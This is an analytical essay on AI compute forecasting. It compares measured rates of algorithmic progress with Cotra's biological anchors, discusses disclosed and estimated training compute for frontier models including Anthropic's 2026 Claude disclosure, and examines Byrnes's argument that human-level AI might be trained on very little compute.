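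Company insiders give higher numbers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at 40% of its top speed instead of the usual 60%, and engineers then get it back to 60%. They may call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. But someone who estimates training compute from the number of chips, assuming 60%, has already included that gain, so counting it again makes the estimate of effective compute 1.5 times too large.

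### What carries over to a small budget

The measured rates are higher where the training runs are larger:

| Estimate | Size of the training runs | Yearly fall in the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, without better data | 10^16 FLOP | about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data together | up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1-fold |
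| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | many sizes | 2.8-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | the most capable models of each date | 6-fold |

The estimates cover different years and measures of performance, so the table is only suggestive. The two figures from Gundlach and colleagues are the most directly comparable because they come from the same method.

A scale-dependent algorithm lowers the requirement by a larger factor for a hard task than for an easy one, but the hard task still needs far more compute. If b is 20% larger than a, as in the earlier example, and the old and new algorithms are equally good at 10^15 FLOP, then a task that took 10^30 FLOP with the old algorithm takes about 3 × 10^27 with the new one, a reduction of about 300-fold. A task that took 10^20 FLOP takes about 1.5 × 10^19, a reduction of only about sevenfold. Somebody with a small compute budget can't get the 300-fold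 reduction, because it requires a run of around 10^27 FLOP.

So the rate measured on the largest models should not be used to project when the requirement will fit on a small machine. At that rate, threefold a year, a requirement of 10^30 FLOP would fall in 15 years to 10^23, about a third of what GPT-3 took. At the rates measured in small runs, 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the same fall would take 34 to 61 years. These figures, too, assume that developers keep finding improvements at the same pace.

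The gains from better data might carry over well to small models, since filtering seems to help them most. But Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much more careful selection can help. Distillation works very well for small models, but only after somebody has trained a large model that can do the task. It would greatly reduce the compute needed for the second human-level system, but not for the first.

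All of these studies measured improvements to neural networks that learn from very large sets of examples. They provide little evidence about a different kind of learning algorithm, such as the one Byrnes expects, which might do well with little compute from the start.

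## How the estimates compare with actual training runs

Forecasts in FLOP are hard to check against later training runs because AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their leading models. Most of the available figures are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, according to Bachler's *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026). Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) reports that researchers have no estimate for half of the notable models, and that most of these are frontier models.

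Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3 as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Disclosed: OpenAI published the parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Outside estimate by Epoch AI, perhaps 31-fold off |
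| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | about 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Disclosed: Meta published the parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | more than 10^26 FLOP | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | less than 10^26 FLOP | Disclosed by Anthropic, as an upper limit only |
| Most other leading models of the past year | 2025–26 | unknown | No disclosure and no usable estimate |

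In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the compute used in the largest training run to keep growing 4.6-fold a year. On that trend, the largest run would use well over 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies can count how many did, but at least one leading company has mostly trained its models with less than that.

### Anthropic's disclosure

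In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting both pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and many took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The disclosure accompanied Kaplan's article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

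Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

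Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also contains evidence that reinforcement learning can raise capability while a model's error in predicting text stays the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical errors, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scores 137 to o3's 149. This is a problem for Barnett and Besiroglu's method, which measures performance by the error in predicting text. Their figure is an upper bound, so it could still be correct, but it may be far more compute than is needed.

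Anthropic's statement is about "most" models and gives no figure for any of them. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, discusses the statement in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He also suspects that one of the smaller models learned partly from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one, just as DistilBERT's doesn't include BERT's.

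Other companies may need more compute than Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he doesn't have their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic also has an interest in reporting low compute, since it has been arguing that laws should cover smaller training runs. More detail would therefore be useful, but this interest is hardly a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim about its own compute, because regulators could check it.

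### How outsiders got it wrong

Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His reasoning began with the price of using the model. Price and profit margin give the cost of producing a token, and the speed of the chips turns that cost into a number of operations, which indicates how many parameters work on each token. A rule of thumb then gives the number of training tokens. He arrived at 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter:

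6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure he revised this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Compute grows with the square of the number of parameters in this calculation, because the number of tokens is proportional to the number of parameters. Nesov's original parameter count was 1.4 times the new one, which alone doubles the compute, and the higher ratio of tokens to parameters doubles it again.

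He had overestimated the model's size partly because he assumed that Anthropic's chips achieve 60–70% of their top speed when serving users. If they achieve only about 40%, the same money buys fewer operations per token, so the model must be smaller. He had also assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, which the chips of the time process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An estimate of training compute based on the number of chips and the length of the run will be off by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong number format.

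The new inputs are also guesses, chosen to fit what Anthropic disclosed. The original assumptions were each reasonable, but together they produced a fourfold error for a well-studied family of models.

A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, because Anthropic probably designed it to fit the memory of a particular generation of Google's chips. The commenter also guesses that about 800 billion parameters are active for each token. At 60 training tokens per active parameter, training Mythos would have taken about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make it one of the exceptions to Anthropic's "most".

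### Which anchors the runs have reached

Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with a 2026 training run requires converting that run into effective compute. Six and a half years of progress make a run of 10^26 FLOP equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP if algorithms improve threefold a year, 10^31 if they improve sixfold, and 3 × 10^32 if they improve tenfold, which is Ho's best guess.

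| Anchor | Median with 2020 algorithms | Has a run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before Cotra's adjustments | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, even without counting better algorithms |
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 FLOP | Yes, at threefold a year or more |
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | Only at about sixfold a year or more |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | No |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | No |
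| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | No |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | No |

Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime estimate, about 10^24 FLOP, before any of the others. GPT-4 probably exceeded it about twentyfold in 2023, and Grok 3 exceeded it more than a hundredfold. GPT-4 was not human-level AI by most definitions, so the algorithms of 2023 could not produce an adult's abilities with the amount of computation a brain performs during childhood. Anyone who expected human-level AI as soon as training runs reached 10^24 FLOP was wrong.

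Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand for this reason, so she was not one of those people. The failure is also weak evidence about other algorithms, because a disappointing run tests only the algorithm it used.

The 2026 training runs support different conclusions depending on whether today's AI counts as human-level. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI to find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet, something very few people could do. But none of the six models in Epoch AI's November trial met Epoch's standard for an employee. If the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are human-level, then human-level AI now requires at most a hundred times the brain's estimated lifetime compute. If they aren't, current methods need either more compute than that or something compute can't supply, such as better training environments.

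Forecasters would therefore learn much more from a success than they do from a failure. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in 2027 were transformative, the requirement at that time would be at most that much, and the long-horizon and evolution medians would be far too high under any plausible rate of algorithmic progress. Until a model succeeds, those medians remain untested, as does Davidson's estimate of 10^36 FLOP for automating all cognitive tasks.

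Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the anchor with a horizon of seconds must be too low, because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours. This confuses Cotra's horizon length, which concerns training, with METR's task time horizon, which concerns what the finished model can do. Developers trained these models mostly to predict the next token, which has a horizon of about a second in Cotra's sense. If such models can do hours of work, that is evidence for short horizons. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks weakens this evidence but doesn't make it evidence for long horizons.

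### Why the forecast of the 2050s looks too late

Few forecasters expect Cotra's original median of 2052 for transformative AI to prove right, though it still could. Alexander puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. To find out what went wrong, Alexander compared her inputs with Epoch AI's later data, drawing on John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model with those data.

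**Spending.** Cotra projected that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and 1.4 times as much each year after that. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, released early that year, cost about $400 million to train, so her starting figure was somewhat high. Her growth rate was too low. Crox, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that spending on the largest runs is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

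**Price.** Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024 for an hour on the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ÷ $1.95 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

That is within a factor of two of the forecast, five years ahead. Her price trend of 1.3-fold a year was also close to the trend of 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year in Crox's data.

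Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs, but the omission was small. Rising spending and falling compute prices together increase training compute by a factor of 3.4 to 4 a year. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which leaves a factor of perhaps 1.2 a year for longer runs. Companies also can't keep lengthening runs for many years, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it comes out.

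Cotra's forecasts of training budgets and compute prices imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February of that year. The forecast was quite accurate for one made when GPT-3 was new.

Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She predicted that the compute requirement would fall 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year, depending on the anchor, while Epoch AI's figure is threefold. Alexander blames her reliance on AlexNet. Matching its performance was an achievement in 2012 but an easy target for later researchers, and measured progress can be ten times as fast on harder targets. Cotra also chose a rate below even the 1.7-fold AlexNet rate, which made the error larger.

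### Reconciling the growth rates

According to Alexander, the older forecasts expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Crox puts the expected growth at 2.5-fold and the actual growth at 12-fold.

The measured rates are nearly the same calculation. Both multiply threefold algorithmic progress by the growth in physical compute:

Alexander: 3.6 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7 (with rounding)

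Crox: 4 × 3 = 12

In Alexander's post, 3.6 is both the growth in effective compute that the old models expected and the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured. The match seems to be a coincidence.

The older rates probably differ because they cover different years. Crox's 2.5 comes from the online version of Davidson's model, and it is close to Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025:

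1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.41 (medium-horizon algorithms) ≈ 2.6

Cotra expected compute to grow much faster in the years before 2025. Going from GPT-3 to a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in five years requires 4.2-fold growth a year. The average for 2020 to 2030 is then about 2.8-fold a year, and multiplying by 1.3 for algorithms gives Alexander's figure of 3.6. For the years since 2025, the fair comparison is between 2.6 and roughly 11 or 12.

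### Rates and ceilings

Alexander thinks that correcting Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress would alone have brought her forecast very close to today's forecasts. But Cotra also assumed that algorithms could reduce the medium-horizon requirement by at most a thousandfold, and she limited the budget to 1% of GDP. A rough version of her model suggests that Alexander is right only if one of these limits is also removed. This version uses only the medium-horizon anchor and applies the limits abruptly, where Cotra applied them gradually.

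| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the medium-horizon median becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Compute of the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, within the budget ceiling | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, up to the thousandfold ceiling | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year with no ceiling | 2032 |
| Both rates, with no ceiling on algorithms | 2030 |

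Faster growth alone doesn't change the result in this version, because budgets and algorithms still reach the same ceilings before 2044. At threefold a year, algorithms had improved more than a thousandfold by late 2026, so they had already reached the limit Cotra set for the rest of the century. The contrast would be smaller with her smoother curves. Still, the ceiling contributed as much to the forecast's error as the growth rate did, and it has received less attention.

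Crox's re-run has a similar complication. Alexander reports that Epoch AI's numbers move Davidson's model to 2030. In fact they move full automation only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest comes from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research. Davidson's model puts about 5.3 orders of magnitude between that level and full automation, and Crox put the systems of the time at about 10^27 effective FLOP:

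10^27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP

Davidson's own figure was 10^36. This change alone moves the date to 2032, and the two together move it to late 2028. Crox then assumed growth in spending would slow, and settled on an average of 2030, with 2026 for an aggressive scenario and 2035 for a conservative one.

The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. It affects the forecast as much as all of Epoch AI's measurements, so the re-run does not show that better data alone would have produced a forecast of 2030. The aggressive scenario has already proved wrong, because AI did not automate the whole economy in 2026.

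Anthropic's disclosure complicates the explanation further. If frontier models in 2026 took less compute than the trend implies and still improved as quickly as expected, algorithms must have improved by more than threefold a year, at least at Anthropic. OpenAI's data also suggest faster algorithmic progress, but less clearly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Without knowing how much compute those models were trained with, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this came from better algorithms and how much from bigger training runs. Improvement on capability tests has not sped up as much.

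### Where the rest of the compute goes

Many single training runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP even as total spending on compute grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These growth rates come from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI.

| Spending on compute | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
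|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.43 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | nearly $10 billion in three months |
| OpenAI | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | – |

At the price estimated above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in that quarter. GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, about 6% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had access to more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a million H100s do 10^26 FLOP in about three days. They could do 10^27 in a month if engineers could use them all for one training run.

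Serving users takes a large share of compute spending. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with about $2.7 billion going to running models for customers and $4.1 billion to research and development. Smaller companies with fewer customers spend an even larger share on research. In the first half of 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research and $9 million on serving its models.

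Besides final training runs, research compute goes to small-scale tests, unreleased models, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, for which Anthropic maintains thousands of practice environments. AI systems now use some of this compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute and safety work used about 6%.

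The runs were modest even though the companies had enough computing capacity to make their largest ones bigger. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of more than threefold a year. The companies mostly found better uses for the chips. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, and if Kaplan is right about algorithms, an experiment that makes every later run more efficient can be worth more than doubling the compute of a single run.

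Cotra's model has no place for this choice, because it treats the budget for the largest run as the thing that grows.

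## The argument that human-level AI could be trained on very little compute

Leading AI models now take around 10^26 FLOP to train. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks people will eventually train a human-level system with less than a thousandth of that. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that "something like one consumer gaming GPU" will be enough to run such a system and even to train it from scratch. He expects this to come from a learning algorithm like the brain's, which nobody has found yet, rather than from language models, which he thinks will never reach human level by his definition.

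The basic sum is short. If a brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, then over its first 20 years it performs:

10^14 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 1,600 times less than 10^26. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would take about 24 years to do this much computation, and a thousand of them would take nine days if the work could be split perfectly. It would cost roughly $90,000 at the price Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid for compute in 2024.

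Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish training in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at full speed do about 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, so his schedule requires the program to learn several times as much per operation as a child does. He thinks it could, partly because children spend much of their time on things a developer wouldn't care about.

Byrnes's calculation is the same as Cotra's lifetime anchor, except that he assumes the brain does less computation per second and learns for fewer years. Cotra multiplied her figure by a thousand because no known algorithm learned as efficiently as a child. Byrnes makes no such adjustment because he is asking about an algorithm that does. GPT-3 was trained in 2020 with five times as much compute as he estimates and didn't come close to human level, so his estimate depends on the algorithm being different.

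In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave 75% odds that one RTX 4090 could run such a system at human speed, and 85% odds that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates are for about three years after the method becomes widely known. He gave no odds for training the system on one card. Estimating that also requires an assumption about how long the system has to learn.

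### A learning algorithm that fits in the genome

The argument starts from the human brain. People found companies and invent scientific theories without anyone redesigning their brains for the job, so some algorithm can do these things using only as much computation as a brain does.

Byrnes thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out more or less random and is repeated across about 100 million similar units. Human brains have also had little time to evolve since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and the same design that worked on the African savannah later allowed humans to develop farming and rockets.

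Psychologists who think evolution built many specialised modules into the mind would not accept that the cortex is so uniform. Against them, Byrnes falls back on the size of the genome. The genome holds about 750 megabytes for the whole body, while storing the strengths of 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take more than 100,000 times as much. The genome can therefore specify how a brain learns, but very little of what an adult knows.

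The genome's small size is also the usual reply to the objection that evolution was one long training run, which would put the compute needed to produce a human mind closer to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that leading models take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good signals to learn from, and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

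The reply works against the view that a developer would have to repeat evolution for every training run. It has little bearing on how hard the recipe is to find, and evolution needed an enormous search to find it. Also, 750 megabytes is not small for a program. Samuel Knoche, who disputes Byrnes's compute figure in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), thinks the code to train a human-level AI might fit in a few hundred lines, but the genome has room for a program thousands of times longer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain looks far more complex to him than a language model, and that language models took years of work even though a 30-page guide could explain them. Byrnes accepts that the brain has some finely tuned complexity, but thinks a small team could work it out by trial and error.

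### Whether 10^14 operations a second is enough

Byrnes estimates the brain's speed from the low end of Carlsmith's inputs: 10^14 synapses, about 0.1 spikes per second at each, and one FLOP per spike. That comes to 10^13 FLOP/s, so 10^14 FLOP/s leaves a factor of ten to spare. He thinks Carlsmith's higher synapse count comes partly from treating every neuron as a large cortical cell with thousands of synapses.

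He would also reduce the estimate by another large factor, "like maybe a factor of 100", because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify the number, but he illustrates the idea with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer trying to reproduce the console exactly in software struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the clock speed. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had run rougher imitations that played the same games perfectly well.

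Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware, disagreed in the comments. He accepts 10^14 synaptic events a second but doubts that a graphics card can process them at its advertised speed. The card reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning that a neuron connects to only a small share of its neighbours, so a programmer would have to fill the gaps with zeros and the card would waste most of its time multiplying them. Cannell estimates that this takes 10^15 connections, updated 100 times a second:

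10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Twenty years at that speed is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, not far below the 10^26 FLOP used in today's training runs. If Cannell is right about this, most of the reduction in compute disappears.

Byrnes replies that ordinary dense networks seem to get at least as much thinking out of each operation as the brain does. Suppose a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, using 10^13 FLOP per second, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds. The thought then takes 10^13 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Byrnes estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12 for the pass, so GPT-3's advantage is closer to threefold. Cannell, using slightly different figures, found the two roughly equal.

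Nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 amounts to a thought. But if the comparison is even roughly fair, a graphics card doesn't need to do a thousand times as much arithmetic as the brain to handle language. That supports Byrnes, but only for a skill that AI already has, and nobody can make the same comparison for inventing a scientific theory.

### How much an adult brain stores

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so if a human-level system needed a byte for each of the brain's synapses, it would take thousands of these cards to hold it. But Byrnes originally argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it contains about 100 times as much knowledge as any person about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on. A person would then store about 1 gigabyte of such knowledge. That knowledge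 takes up perhaps a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. He got the same answer by assuming that a person permanently stores 100 bits every second for 25 years.

This is about a thousandth of a bit for each of 10^14 synapses, which seems very wasteful. Byrnes offers a partial explanation. The visual cortex consists of many small patches, each dealing with one part of the scene, and each patch has to learn to detect edges for itself. An artificial network can learn this once and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

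One commenter objected that the estimate assumes its conclusion, because it treats a 2022 language model as already containing everything human-level language requires. Byrnes thinks people's advantage over such models is in working out things they don't already know, and he attributes it to a better algorithm rather than more stored knowledge.

In June 2024 Byrnes made two corrections. First, he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Compressed as ordinary English, those books might take up only 3 gigabytes, but Peek could also memorise phone books, which compress badly. Second, Byrnes conceded that he had confused the information a brain stores with the capacity it needs. A brain may have to track a vast number of tentative ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence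 builds up for one of them. This would explain why developers get better small models by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one directly.

Byrnes left his odds unchanged because he had allowed for errors of this size and thinks that tracking tentative ideas accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity. That is reasonable for running a finished system. The corrections more seriously weaken the idea of training one on a gaming card, because 100 gigabytes is four times the card's memory and the spare capacity matters most during learning. His more practical version still holds, since ten H100s have about 800 gigabytes of memory in total.

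Besides storing the numbers, the card has to move them from memory to its processors. The RTX 4090 moves about 10^12 bytes a second, enough to read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second or 100 gigabytes ten times. Cannell thinks a brain-sized circuit needs roughly one byte for every operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, which would take 100 cards. He doesn't think compression helps, because compact storage usually requires extra computation. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it uses every parameter to work out the colour of a single point. A larger table could supply the colour in a few steps.

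Byrnes answers that most of what a person knows seems to be inactive at any moment. Somebody may fail to connect a painting with a drawing from school until a friend gives a hint, which wouldn't happen if the brain searched its whole memory several times a second. This bottleneck may also limit training less than it limits running one system. If many copies learn at once using the same stored numbers, the card can read each number once and use it for all of them. This requires an algorithm that can combine what the copies learn, which Byrnes assumes is possible.

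Cannell himself estimates that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. That is too many to run in a basement, but a small fraction of the more than one million H100 equivalents that Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025. His estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s is therefore the more serious challenge to the claim that training could take very little compute.

### Yudkowsky's home computer

Compared with Byrnes, Yudkowsky guesses that human-level AI could run on much less compute. He guesses that a 286 chip would be enough for a program written by a superintelligence, and that a home computer from 1995 would be enough for the best program people might ever write. A typical home computer of that year performed perhaps 10^8 operations a second, a millionth of Byrnes's figure for the brain. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

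One critic he cites argues that a 286 couldn't see. Processing live video takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame, which is more than the chip can do. This objection isn't decisive, because blind people are no less intelligent and a program could process only part of the picture.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a 286's 16 megabytes to hold enough knowledge about it. The chip is probably also too slow to work out what it can't store. A 1995 computer also had a hard disk, but it usually held a gigabyte or less. That is well below Byrnes's original figure of 10 gigabytes, but he meant that figure as an upper limit, so it doesn't rule the computer out. Byrnes's own argument doesn't depend on the claim or gain any support from it.

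### Twenty years or several hundred million

Byrnes's low training figure depends on the human ratio of training compute to a year of running compute, which is 20, where Karnofsky's ratio for AI was "several hundred million". Most of the difference comes from how much data the system has to learn from. Learning from a token costs a language model three times as much as processing one when it runs, whatever the model's size, so:

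training compute ÷ one year of running = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens processed in a year

A model running at three tokens a second, about human reading speed, processes 9.5 × 10^7 tokens a year. The ratio is then about 9,500 for GPT-3 and 1.1 million for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model trained on 120 times as much text. A ratio of 300 million corresponds to about 10^16 training tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on that many tokens should have 5 × 10^14 parameters, roughly the number of synapses in the brain.

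Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, uses this rule to explain why humans learn from so little data. It implies that a network with 10^14 parameters should learn from 2 × 10^15 tokens, which a person would need about 20 million years to take in. Human lives are far shorter, so evolution produced a large brain that learns from very little experience. On this view, our low ratio of experience to brain size results from our lifespan and doesn't show that we have a better algorithm.

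Byrnes sees "a kernel of truth" in this but doubts it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain stores too little information for its synapses to count as parameters, and he sees no reason why a rule for transformers should apply to the cortex. People's skills also tend to level off with practice, which would be odd if they needed millions more years of experience.

The scaling law itself gives another reason for doubt. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the part of the error that training could still remove is about 0.3 for GPT-3. It would be about 2 for a brain-sized transformer, with 10^14 parameters, trained on only the 200 million or so words a person meets by adulthood. The formula was never fitted to models with so many parameters and so little data. Taken at face value, though, it implies that such a transformer would use language far worse than GPT-3, and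 people plainly don't.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

The 200 million figure comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who assumes people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Knoche estimates a child's total by age 12 at about 100 million words, and also lists how much text several recent models were trained on.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by age 12 | 100 million | half |
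| Person, by adulthood | 200 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 times |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 times |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 times |

Children sometimes manage with even less. Byrnes mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children developed without a grammatical language to copy. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not produce any.

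The table leaves out everything a child sees. Knoche estimates that one eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and that both eyes together send only about 12 million bits of distinct information a second because their views mostly overlap. Over 12 years of waking life this comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits, so by this count the child has more data than the model, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

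The abilities of people born blind are the best evidence that this comparison is misleading. Byrnes replied to Knoche that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant. Gwern, a writer on AI, similarly argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf and blind people may do worse on language tests but often have a normal ability to reason about new problems. Gwern also considers whether children learn so much because they choose what to explore. That could in theory close the whole gap, but what children actually choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

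A larger network needs less data, so the brain's size could account for some of the difference. Dwarkesh Patel works out how much, using the scaling law. In a model that divides its compute in the best way, the error due to limited size is β/α times the error due to limited data. An infinitely large model has no error of the first kind, so it can afford more of the second, and it needs less data by a factor of:

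(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

This saving is far too small for more parameters alone to give a transformer a child's efficiency. Current models have fewer parameters for their data than is optimal under the formula, so the possible saving is larger for them, about 190-fold for Qwen3-4B. But that still leaves 190 billion tokens, nearly a thousand times what a person gets.

Knoche thinks many of the most striking comparisons are unfair. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after years of learning about objects and movement. Knoche describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the things players normally recognise in a simple video game, such as ladders and monsters. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the disguised version.

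Byrnes agrees that the driving comparison is unfair and proposes a fairer one, in which an existing general-purpose algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in a car. He says no known algorithm would learn to drive that way, or somebody would have done it already. Knoche partly disagrees. He gives 60% odds that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns video games, could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving experience.

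### Whether learning from little data takes little compute

Even if people learn from far less data than machines do, they may not learn with less computation. EfficientZero V2 beats the average human score across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, though it still fails badly at some of them. It learns this quickly by predicting the results of possible moves and training repeatedly on past games. Knoche expects most methods of this kind to save data by using more compute on each example. He thinks training a human-level system will probably take more than a thousand times the compute that the best consumer GPU can provide, though he accepts that a finished system might run on one.

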